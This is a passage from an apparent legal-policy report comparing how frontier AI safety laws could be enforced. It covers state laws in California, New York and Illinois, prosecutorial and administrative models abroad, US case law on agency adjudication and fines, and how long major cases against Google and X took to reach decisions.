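In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a company to do something new, but generally doesn't suspend one that forbids it from doing something. For example, if a court ordered OpenAI to build a more secure test environment, the company might not have to comply until it had lost its appeal. A ban on testing in the old environment would apply immediately.

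### New York and Illinois

New York separates expertise from the power to sue more clearly than California does. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office can also make rules, but the Attorney General brings the lawsuits. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

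California's Office of Emergency Services has a much smaller role in making rules. It can let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of SB 53's, but it cannot add to their duties. A third body, the Department of Technology, will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

New York's design lets one office build technical knowledge through regular contact with developers while another concentrates on litigation. The weak point is the handover between them. The financial regulator might consider a developer's safety practices inadequate, but the Attorney General could still decline to sue, judging the case too uncertain or other cases more important. If the Attorney General did sue, the office's lawyers would have to explain the developer's failings to a judge, though neither they nor the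 judge would have supervised the company.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Illinois was the first to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An audit could make a later lawsuit easier, but only if the auditor was willing to criticise its client. If an auditor had checked GPT-5.3-Codex against OpenAI's framework, the state could have started with the auditor's written findings instead of trying to reconstruct the company's decisions from subpoenaed documents.

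By early December 2026, no suit, settlement or formal demand under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had become public. The subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI rested on California's general powers and older laws.

### An expert agency that has to sue

A prosecutorial regulator can have much more expertise than a state law office. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) employs economists and technical specialists as well as lawyers, and enforces both competition and consumer law. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before it sues. It can also accept binding promises from companies and issue relatively small fixed penalties for some breaches of consumer law, but it has to persuade the Federal Court to impose most penalties.

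The ACCC's case against Trivago, a hotel comparison website, depended on how an algorithm worked. Trivago advertised that its site helped users find the cheapest rates. The ACCC sued in August 2018, alleging that the ranking algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago. Expert evidence showed that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings, and the judge ruled for the ACCC in January 2020. Trivago appealed and lost later that year, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

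A judge without a technical background can therefore decide a case about a complicated algorithm if an expert agency prepares it well. But the experts in the ACCC's case had records of what the website had shown its users, and could count how often the cheapest offer came first. There may be nothing so easy to count in a dispute over whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The ACCC also had to wait more than three and a half years for the penalty.

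Australia's penalties show that the prosecutorial model can include large fines. For serious breaches of competition or consumer law, the court can now order a company to pay up to A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's turnover during the breach in place of three times the benefit. The California legislature chose SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation and could raise it without creating a new agency.

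### Why most cases settle

Most cases of this kind never reach a judgment after trial. In Bonta's privacy cases, which are typical, his office searches an industry for violations and then negotiates with the companies responsible. *Privacy & Identity Theft*, from the California Attorney General's Office, lists settlements with the retailer Sephora and the streaming service Sling TV that began this way. The search that led to the Sling TV settlement also led to a $2.75 million settlement with an entertainment company in February 2026, the largest under the state's privacy law at that point, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date*.

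Both sides settle because they can estimate the result of a trial and avoid the cost of holding one. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner developed the standard model of this bargain in the early 1970s. Suppose a developer would have to pay $10 million if it lost, and both sides think the state has a 60% chance of winning. The expected payment is $6 million. If a trial would also cost the developer $4 million in legal fees and the state $2 million, the developer can expect to lose $10 million by going to trial and the state can expect to gain $4 million. Both do better with any settlement between those two amounts.

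The bargain fails when the two sides disagree too much about the likely result. Let *J* be the payment if the state wins, *p*ₛ and *p*_d the state's and the developer's estimates of the chance of that happening, and *c*ₛ and *c*_d their legal costs. A settlement is possible only if

(*p*ₛ − *p*_d) × *J* ≤ *c*ₛ + *c*_d.

Suppose *J* is $100 million, and the state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning while the developer thinks the state's chance is 20%. With the same legal costs as before, the state will accept no less than $58 million and the developer will pay no more than $24 million, so they go to trial. Such disagreement is more likely in the first few cases because no court has interpreted SB 53. Once judges have ruled on some of them, the two sides' estimates should get closer.

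The model leaves out some things that matter to each side. A developer may pay extra to avoid an injunction that delays a release, or a trial that makes its engineers' messages public. An attorney general may accept less money in return for better safety practices, or refuse a generous offer in order to seek a ruling that binds other companies.

If the two sides agree, they usually ask the court to approve a *consent judgment*. It typically requires the company to pay money, to do or stop doing certain things, and to report on its progress, and it states that the company admits no wrongdoing. In return, the state gives up its claims over the conduct in question. In the Codex case, OpenAI might agree to define long-range autonomy, test every new model for it and let an outside expert check the results.

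A consent judgment is a court order, so it is easier to enforce than the commitments the European Commission can accept under the AI Act. If OpenAI violated the judgment, California would have to prove only that breach, without reopening the original dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The court could punish the company for contempt or, if the order was issued under the Unfair Competition Law, impose a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation.

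The judge may also reject the deal. Volkswagen and the ACCC agreed on a A$75 million penalty for the carmaker's cheating on diesel emissions tests, but in 2019 the judge found this far too low and ordered Volkswagen to pay A$125 million. Volkswagen appealed and lost.

Attorneys general sometimes negotiate without filing a suit. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, Bonta had a say because he oversees charitable assets in California. After investigating for a year and a half, he said he had secured concessions that would ensure the company prioritised safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later, he sued OpenAI for putting growth ahead of safety.

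### Where a case can stall

The state may never learn enough to start a case. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the Attorney General needs a reason to ask for them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a group like the Midas Project cannot use them to build a complaint. The state can sue on partial evidence and use discovery to find the rest, as Bonta appears to be doing in his suit against OpenAI, but a judge may dismiss the complaint before discovery produces anything useful.

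Litigation is also expensive, and a state that sues a frontier developer has to find its own experts. Bonta has been building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Even so, a case over a single violation of SB 53 could easily cost more than the $1 million it might bring in. States can share the cost by suing together. Bonta led dozens of attorneys general to an $18 billion settlement with Meta over harm to young people's mental health, according to Duffy and Stelter's *Who is Rob Bonta?*. Unlike a skipped safety test, though, that case involved a large sum and harm that the states said had already happened.

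Generalist judges add to the uncertainty, and the facts may change while they consider a case. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising personal social networking and lost in November 2025, partly because the judge found that the company by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that many observers concluded that antitrust cases move too slowly for the technology. Later changes would not erase a past breach of SB 53, but they could weaken the case for an injunction, since a developer could argue that it had replaced the model and safeguards in question.

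An attorney general who sues under a new law also risks having a court invalidate it. xAI has asked a federal court to block a California statute that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, warns that developers could use the same constitutional arguments against other AI transparency laws. A developer that Bonta sued under SB 53 could raise these arguments in its defence. It could also argue that federal law overrides SB 53, if Congress passes a bill to that effect. However, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the proposed FRONTIER Act would displace only weaker state laws.

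The Unfair Competition Law is a safer choice because courts have applied it for decades. Florida made a similar choice in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's consumer protection law and general rules on negligence and nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). These older laws may be enough to punish a developer for misleading the public. But while attorneys general rely on them, no court will decide what SB 53 requires of a developer whose framework is ambiguous, and OpenAI's reading of its own framework will stand.

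## Separating functions inside one agency, and what courts require

A prosecutorial regulator may spend years persuading a judge that a developer broke the rules. The European Commission can decide that question itself, but the same officials in its AI Office can investigate a developer and then draft the decision to fine it. A legislature that wants to avoid both problems can let one agency investigate and decide, but require *internal separation*, meaning rules that keep investigators and decision-makers apart.

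Rules separating investigation from decision-making within an agency differ mainly in how far up the agency they reach. Courts in Europe and the United States have generally put less weight on these rules than on what happens after an agency decides, especially whether someone independent can re-examine the facts.

### Administrative law judges in the United States

Suppose Congress created an AI commission modeled on the FTC, and the commission's staff suspected that a developer had skipped safety tests it had promised to run. If the commissioners accepted the staff's recommendation to issue a complaint, the agency's own *administrative law judge* would hear the case first.

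Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, investigators and prosecutors may not supervise this judge, and nobody who worked on the developer's case, or on one with related facts, may advise on the decision. The Act also bars the judge from discussing disputed facts with either side in private. Other rules stop the agency from rating the judge's work or paying the judge a bonus. The agency can dismiss the judge only if a separate board finds good cause.

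The US Administrative Procedure Act bars an agency's prosecutors from discussing the facts of a case privately with the judge, but it exempts the heads of the agency from its separation rules. Commissioners can therefore vote for the complaint, hear the appeal and replace the judge's findings with their own. In 2022 an administrative law judge at the Federal Trade Commission ruled for Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines that had bought the cancer-testing company Grail. The commissioners reversed him in 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Later that year an appeals court set the order aside because the commissioners had used the wrong legal test for part of Illumina's defence, although it accepted much of their reasoning.

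The developer in the example would therefore make its final argument within the agency to people who had read the staff's confidential recommendation and publicly accused the developer. The President can also now dismiss those people without cause. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) links this change to how the FTC judges cases as well as how it is staffed.

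Separation can also fail through simple administrative error. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, admitted that support staff in its enforcement division had opened confidential memos in which lawyers outside the division advised the commissioners on pending cases. The access rights on a database were too broad. The SEC dismissed 42 cases the following year. An AI regulator that kept test results and legal advice on shared systems would run the same risk.

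The judge's protection against dismissal may not last either. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that the SEC's judges were too strongly protected. The Supreme Court did not address that point when it decided the same case, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Challenge to DOL Internal Judge System Goes Before Third Circuit* (2025).

### The Regulatory Decisions Committee in the United Kingdom

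The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) extends this separation to its own final decisions. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires at least one person who did not gather the evidence to take part in a decision to penalise a firm. In contested disciplinary cases, the FCA goes further and leaves the decision to its Regulatory Decisions Committee. The Committee is part of the FCA but separate from its management, has its own lawyers, and draws most of its members from outside the FCA's staff.

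A typical case takes the following course:

1. The investigators send the firm a preliminary report and consider its comments. A lawyer who has not worked on the case then checks it.
2. The case team asks the Committee to issue a *warning notice*, which sets out the accusation and the proposed penalty.
3. The firm sees the evidence and replies to the Committee in writing, and in person if it wishes.
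4. The Committee drops the case or issues a *decision notice*.
5. The firm can refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, within 28 days.

The Tribunal decides the case afresh and can hear evidence that the Committee never saw. The FCA cannot impose the fine while the Tribunal is considering the case, so a firm that disagrees with the Committee gets a new decision from outside the FCA before it has to pay. Neither the FTC's procedure nor the AI Act offers this.

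The Committee prevents the head of enforcement from deciding a contested case, but some risk of prejudgment remains because the Committee approves the accusation after hearing only from the case team, and later judges whether that accusation was right. The UK also had to strengthen this separation after a dispute with the insurer Legal & General exposed weaknesses in the process. A 2005 review recommended that the Committee get its own lawyers and that firms see what the case team told it.

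Many cases never reach the Committee. Senior FCA staff approve settlements, and a firm that settles early gets a 30% discount on its fine. A firm that chooses instead to put its case to people who did not investigate it loses that discount. In 2021 the FCA also moved many urgent decisions, such as restricting a firm's business, from the Committee to FCA staff so that it could act faster. A frontier AI regulator would probably face the same pressure to act quickly, since its most important decision might be whether to stop a release planned for that week.

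A committee that judged whether a developer's tests were adequate would also have trouble finding members, because they would need to understand model evaluations but have no ties to the developer or its rivals. If the pool of independent evaluators is as small as Christoph reports, the regulator would be recruiting both its decision-makers and the experts who advise its investigators from the same few people.

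### Adjudication officers in Ireland

Ireland had reason to be careful because its constitution reserves the administration of justice for judges, apart from "limited functions" outside criminal law. Until 2023, its competition authority could not impose or seek civil fines for cartels or abuses of market power. A 2019 EU directive required every member state to provide for such fines. The Irish parliament responded with the Competition (Amendment) Act 2022, which took effect in September 2023.

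Under the Act, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission investigates and sends the company a *statement of objections*, a formal accusation that the company can reply to. To seek a fine, the Commission refers the case to *adjudication officers*. A government minister appoints them from the Commission's nominees, and the Act requires them to be independent. They can hold an oral hearing and take evidence on oath. If they find a breach more likely than not, they can fine the company up to €10 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

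Even then, the company owes nothing until the High Court confirms the decision. If the company does not appeal, the Commission must still apply for confirmation, and the judge then checks for serious legal errors or a disproportionate fine without rehearing the whole case.

Under this arrangement, the people who bring the accusation never vote on whether it is true, which closes the gap that the American rules leave at the top of an agency. But the Commission still chooses whom to nominate, and its investigators still assemble the file. Court confirmation protects companies that lack the money or confidence to appeal. Frontier developers have plenty of both, so for them it would add a step to every case and change few of the results.

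### The European rule: fines with full review

European human rights law does not require any of these walls, although Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights appears at first to require even more. It entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and an agency that investigates a company and then fines it is not such a tribunal.

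The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as criminal. Since *Engel v. Netherlands* (1976), it has considered how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty could be. A large fine meant to punish and deter can therefore count as criminal even if the statute calls it administrative.

The leading case on agency fines is *Menarini v. Italy* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a pharmaceutical company, €6 million for fixing prices and dividing up the market for diabetes tests. Menarini complained that no independent tribunal with full powers had ever decided its case. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the fine was criminal in nature but ruled against the company. It held that an agency may impose such a fine if the company can then go to a court that offers *full review*, meaning that the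 court can re-examine the facts, the law and the penalty. The judges found that the Italian courts had offered this, because they had examined the authority's evidence and technical assessments and had the power to change the fine.

One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, disagreed with that description. He argued that under Italian case law a court could criticise the authority's technical assessment but could not replace it with its own. His objection matters for AI because a dispute over whether a model has dangerous capabilities may depend almost entirely on the technical assessment. How closely judges examine such findings depends on their expertise as well as their powers.

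The European Union has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a corresponding right. In *KME v. Commission*, decided ten weeks after *Menarini*, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's power to fine companies under competition law. It also said that the EU's lower court, the General Court, could not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review. The AI Act gives the EU courts the same unlimited jurisdiction over fines. A developer's challenge would therefore probably fail if its only argument were that the AI Office had both investigated the case and drafted the decision.

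A developer might have more success with an argument about hearings. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the Strasbourg court found that Italy's financial markets regulator was not impartial enough, partly because its investigating and deciding branches answered to the same president. Review of the fines by an Italian court with full powers would normally have cured the problem, but Italy lost because that court had not held a public hearing. The Commission's procedure for AI developers includes no right to an oral hearing, so the hearing that a developer can request in the General Court is important.

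### Can a court repair a one-sided file?

The European rule rests on the assumption that a good court can correct whatever a biased agency got wrong. This is more plausible for mistakes in reasoning than for missing evidence. A judge who reads a test report can see that the Commission drew the wrong conclusion from it, but will find nothing in the file to suggest that investigators failed to interview the engineer who would have explained the result.

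The Commission made both kinds of error in its case against the chipmaker Intel, and the courts gave Intel a remedy only for the faulty reasoning. In 2006, officials who suspected Intel of paying computer makers to avoid a rival's chips met a senior executive of Dell, one of Intel's customers, and did not make a proper record of the meeting. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. Intel argued that the executive might have said something in its favour, but it could not reconstruct the conversation. In 2017 the Court of Justice agreed that the officials should have recorded the interview, but declined to annul the decision on that ground because Intel had not shown that a record would have helped it. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, more than 12 years after the Commission imposed it, because it found errors in the Commission's economic analysis.

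A frontier developer is better placed than Intel in one respect, because it holds most of the evidence. If investigators ignore test logs that support the developer, it can put those logs before the court. It has much less control over the AI Office's own evaluation of its model. The procedural rules allow the Commission to have the developer's logging switched off, so the evaluators may have the only complete record. Suppose they tried 500 ways of getting a model to write a cyberattack, succeeded with three and described only those three in their report. The judge would need to know about the 497 failures to decide how dangerous the model was. An evaluator who had already concluded that the model was unsafe might not think to keep records of them.

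The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping every prompt and result and requiring the developer to preserve the exact version of the model until appeals are over. Otherwise, a court may be unable to have a test repeated several years later.

Courts also do little to correct bias in the developer's favour. If an agency closes a case too readily because its staff have grown close to the company, the company has no reason to appeal. Outsiders can sometimes challenge such a decision, but they may not know enough to try. Similarly, a developer that has agreed to commitments will rarely ask a judge whether the original suspicion was sound.

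Separating investigators from decision-makers within an agency is useful even where the law does not require it. Before the agency decides, a second group of officials can read the file and send the investigators back to fill gaps, for example by interviewing an engineer who still works at the company and remembers what happened. A judge who receives the case years later usually cannot get that evidence.

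### The American line: from *Withrow* to *Jarkesy*

US courts also began by tolerating agencies that both investigate and decide cases. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then proposed to decide itself whether to suspend his licence. The doctor argued that this denied him *due process*, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It presumed that the board's members were honest, and pointed out that judges who issue arrest warrants may also preside at the trial. A challenger has to show more than the combination itself, such as a personal interest in the outcome or evidence that the decision-makers had already made up their minds.

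*Withrow* remains the law, but companies have since found other ways to attack agency proceedings. One is to sue before the agency has finished its hearing. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let a maker of police body cameras go straight to a federal trial court to argue that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional, because winning after an FTC hearing would not undo the harm of having gone through an unlawful one. The Court did not decide whether the structure was unlawful, and the FTC dropped its case against Axon later that year. A frontier developer could likewise challenge an agency's structure in court while the agency was still hearing the case against it.

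The other legal challenge relies on the right to a jury. The SEC had used its in-house procedure to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), a briefing for Congress, breaks the Court's reasoning into two steps.

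The Court first asked whether the claim was "legal", meaning the kind heard with a jury in the old courts of law rather than in the courts of equity, which mostly issued orders. It gave the most weight to the remedy, a civil penalty, which made the claim legal because it punishes. The resemblance between securities fraud and ordinary fraud confirmed this.

The Court then considered whether an exception for *public rights* applied. This exception, which the Court has never fully defined, lets Congress assign certain disputes to an agency, including those over taxes, immigration, patents and public benefits. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. In *Jarkesy*, it left that decision standing because those rules read like a detailed building code and had no basis in the common law. The exception did not apply to the SEC's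 case because fraud has a very old basis in the common law.

### What the courts have decided since

Lower courts now disagree about how to decide whether a penalty case is more like enforcing a building code or suing for fraud. Some ask whether the statute repackages an old common-law claim. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took this approach when it let the Federal Aviation Administration impose its own fines under rules on carrying flammable paint by air. The Fourth Circuit did the same for health and safety fines on nursing homes in the Medicare programme. It stressed that the government could penalise a home even when no resident had been harmed, whereas a common-law claim normally required an injury.

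Other courts look for a long history of government control over the activity. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that history in banking and allowed a regulator to fine two bank officers in house. But it refused to let a health agency fine a shop in house for selling unauthorised flavoured vapes. The judges compared the case to old lawsuits over bad food and wine, and rejected the argument that the federal tobacco scheme was too new for that comparison.

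The Supreme Court avoided this disagreement in its most important later ruling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data, after an exchange of written arguments and without a jury. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), eight justices upheld the procedure. The ninth, Clarence Thomas, dissented only over whether the companies deserved relief for having paid because they believed they had to.

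The FCC won because its order did not oblige anyone to pay. A company that receives such an order can pay and ask an appeals court to review it, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the Department of Justice may sue within five years, and the government then has to prove the whole case to a jury as if the FCC had found no facts. In the meantime, the company owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties out of a person's wages.

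The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) doubts that the ruling will save many other schemes. Most statutes let a company challenge an agency's order in court, but the judges then accept the agency's findings of fact if enough evidence supports them. A critic of the decision, writing on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, fears instead that it gives agencies a template for getting round *Jarkesy*. Congress could copy the template, and the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) mentions a brief that counted at least 11 other statutes with similar procedures. But the fear seems exaggerated about fines, because a fine that a company may lawfully ignore is a weak substitute for the power the SEC lost. It has more force for reputation. AT&T and Verizon argued that the orders damaged their standing before any jury had heard the case, and the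 Court replied that an ordinary complaint or indictment can do that too.

In March, the Fifth Circuit (2026) extended the reasoning in *Jarkesy*, which concerned fines, to orders when it overturned an FTC decision against Intuit, which sells the tax software TurboTax. The FTC had found Intuit's advertisements for free tax filing deceptive and had restricted its use of the word "free" for 20 years. An order of this kind does not require a jury. But the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Sun Valley Orchards, LLC v. United States Department of Labor* explains that Article III of the Constitution, which creates the federal courts, covers both legal and equitable claims. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that because deceptive advertising resembles fraud and deceit, only a court could decide the claim, whatever the remedy.

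The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, considers this historically wrong. It says that when Congress debated the original FTC Act, supporters defended the agency's orders by arguing that they governed only future conduct. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to decide the question. The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, and Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC’s Cease-and-Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026) describes a holding specifically about deceptive advertising. But Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) predicts that companies will try the same argument against other FTC claims, and notes that one of the judges also criticised the FTC for acting as both prosecutor and judge.

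The FTC has voluntarily begun moving merger cases out of its in-house forum. According to ION Analytics, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, calls it "the new norm" to ask a federal court for a permanent ban on a merger, as the Justice Department does, without also running an in-house case.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about agency fines. The Department of Labor ordered Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, to pay over $550,000 in penalties and back wages after finding that it had mistreated temporary foreign workers. The Third Circuit held that the department's claim resembled a breach of contract and belonged in court. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*, the question on appeal is whether Article III prevents Congress from letting the department make the initial decision.

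KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided at the hearing on 10 November 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the executive branch had gone too far. When Justice Elena Kagan asked why agencies should not always go to court, the government's lawyer replied that this would be "catastrophic", because agencies lack the resources to litigate every case and would leave many violations unpunished. That argument applies less to frontier AI, where a regulator would oversee a handful of companies and might bring one or two cases a year.

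### What a frontier AI regulator could do itself

The table applies both lines of cases to four powers a frontier AI regulator might want. The American column is hypothetical because Congress has not created such an agency.

| Can the agency act without first going to court? | European Union | United States (federal agency) |
|---|---|---|
| Information orders | Yes | Yes, but it needs a court to enforce them |
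| Corrective orders | Yes. **Unsettled:** interim measures under the AI Act | **Unsettled:** the Fifth Circuit forbids them for deceptive advertising; the FTC has long issued them elsewhere |
| Licence decisions | Yes, if a law creates a licence; the AI Act does not | Probably, if Congress creates a licence. **Unsettled:** revoking the licence of a developer already in business |
| Fines | Yes, if a court can give full review | No for claims like securities fraud. **Unsettled:** breaches of detailed safety rules. An agency may issue a non-binding penalty order if a jury can decide afresh |

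Information orders cause the least difficulty. The Supreme Court has long allowed federal agencies to demand documents without proof of a breach, as long as the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. In the United States, a developer that refuses will go before a judge before it can be penalized, whereas the European Commission can fine it directly.

In Europe, corrective orders have to meet less strict legal requirements than fines. An order to isolate a test environment does not punish anyone, so the rules on criminal charges do not apply. The developer still has a right to a court, but the European Court of Human Rights has accepted narrower review in areas such as planning and broadcasting, provided the reviewing court can address the main objections to the decision.

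In the EU, the European Central Bank offers a model for licensing, since it grants and withdraws banking licences itself. For the United States, Klar's *Noncitizen Farm Workers and Visa Enforcement Collide at SCOTUS* quotes a passage in which the Third Circuit suggested that the Labor Department could use its own procedure to bar Sun Valley from the visa programme. By analogy, an agency that could not fine a developer might still be able to exclude it from a licensing scheme, which would hurt the developer far more. The analogy is imperfect because immigration is an old category of public rights, while nobody has ever needed federal permission to train a model, so a court that looks for a long history of government control would not find one.

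Whether an agency's fine would hold up in court depends heavily on how Congress words the duty. A duty to run five specified tests before release resembles the rules on flammable paint, and a developer could break it without hurting anyone. An agency would have a fair chance of defending a fine for that violation. A duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm resembles negligence, a comparison the Fifth Circuit drew in AT&T's case before the Supreme Court reversed it on other grounds. A duty not to mislead the public about safety practices is close to fraud. A duty to follow one's own published framework, as in California's SB 53, falls in between, since a developer could call it either a technical rule or a promise.

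This makes it hard for Congress to choose between listing required tests and imposing a broad duty. A list is the kind of rule an agency can most safely enforce itself, but it may be out of date within a year. A broad duty lasts longer, but cases under it are the most likely to go before a jury, even though they call for more expert judgment.

Congress could avoid some of the uncertainty by letting the developer choose between the agency and a court, because a company can give up its right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service reports that bills that would do this are already before Congress. Congress could also copy the FCC's procedure, but then the Justice Department would decide whether to sue, and it might have other priorities. The Research Service suggests giving the agency its own power to go to court.

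State legislatures have more freedom than Congress because the Seventh Amendment and Article III do not bind state agencies, although state constitutions contain their own jury rights. California's privacy agency already fines companies through its own procedure. New York could in principle let its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services do the same, without waiting for the Supreme Court to rule in the Labor Department's case against a farm.

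## Speed: ordinary cases and emergency orders

In large cases against technology companies, regulators take years to reach a binding decision, whether they can impose fines themselves or have to sue. An agency that can impose its own fines should still be faster because it does not have to wait for a judge, but the advantage is smaller than one might expect because much of the delay comes before anyone makes a formal accusation.

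### The cases against Google

The European Commission opened its Google Shopping case in November 2010. It suspected Google of placing its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and pushing rivals down. In June 2017 it found a breach and fined Google €2.42 billion, and in September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. The Commission's decision took six years and seven months, and the appeals took another seven years.

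The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. The ruling took three years and nine months, so the prosecutorial model looks much faster.

But the American figure leaves out the investigation. The department had sent Google a compulsory demand for documents in August 2019, more than a year before it sued. The 2024 ruling also did not order Google to change anything. Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, about six years after that first demand. The Commission's decision gave Google 90 days to stop, and Google had to comply while it appealed. The two cases took almost the same time from the start of the investigation to a decision on what Google had to change.

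They also concerned different conduct. The American case was about the billions of dollars Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Commission's closest equivalent is its Android case, about the conditions and payments Google used to get its search app onto phones. The Commission opened that case in April 2015 and decided it in July 2018, taking three years and three months, a little over half the American time.

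The Commission handled one Google case twice as fast as another under the same rules. Negotiation explains much of the difference. In Google Shopping, the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, tried three times to reach a settlement based on commitments from Google. The last attempt failed in 2014, and his successor sent Google the formal accusation in April 2015. The decision came 26 months later. An agency that can settle cases can spend years trying to do so, and the AI Act sets no time limit on dialogues with developers.

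The FTC was quicker than either. In 2011 it began to investigate how Google ranked its own services, and it closed that inquiry in January 2013 without bringing a charge. A measure of speed that counts only the cases an authority brings would leave out this inquiry.

### X, and the pace of model releases

The Commission's case against the social network X is a better guide to the AI Act, because it is more recent and the Commission brought it under a regulatory law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, sent its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025, just under two years after it began. The breaches were fairly easy to check. X let anyone buy a blue "verified" badge, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. The Commission left the harder part of the case, on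 illegal content and disinformation, for later. If it opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would reach a decision in December 2028.

A court can match that speed when the question is narrow. In Australia's case against Trivago, the judge ruled on liability 17 months after the regulator sued, again not counting the investigation. Competition cases are slow partly because the authority must define a market and show how the conduct affected it. A case about skipped safety tests would require neither, so it might move faster than the Google cases under any enforcement structure.

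Frontier AI developers release models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, an average of just under nine weeks apart. At that rate, a developer would release about 12 models in the time the Commission took to decide the case against X, and about 23 between the American complaint against Google and the ruling on liability.

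Some rules become stale more slowly. A company may keep the same test environment or security practices through many releases, so a slow decision about them would still be useful.

### Sweden, the United Kingdom and Brazil

Comparisons between countries mix the effect of enforcement structure with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Comparing one country before and after it changes its structure is a better test, at least in principle.

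Until March 2021, the Swedish Competition Authority had to ask a court to fine a company. It now imposes fines itself, and companies can appeal to the same court.

The old system could be very slow. The authority sued the telecoms company TeliaSonera in December 2004 for squeezing its competitors' profit margins. The Stockholm District Court imposed a fine of 144 million kronor seven years later, and an appeal court cut it to 35 million in 2013. Part of the delay came from a request to the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. A later case against the tobacco company Swedish Match went faster. The authority sued in December 2014, won in February 2017 and lost on appeal in June 2018.

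The reform removes the wait between the authority's accusation and the first binding decision, which was seven years in one of these cases and just over two in the other. It is harder to tell whether whole cases have become shorter, because the authority seeks fines in few cases and one long investigation can change the average. Sweden had also moved competition cases to a specialist court in 2016, and the 2021 law, which implemented an EU directive, strengthened the authority's investigative powers. Any improvement could come from those changes.

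The United Kingdom considered moving in the opposite direction. Its Office of Fair Trading both investigated and decided competition cases, and some took many years. It began investigating tobacco prices in 2003 and fined manufacturers and retailers £225 million in 2010, but a tribunal quashed the decision in 2011. In March 2011, the government consulted on three options: improving the existing procedure, creating a new decision-making body within the administrative system, or making the authority prosecute its cases before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

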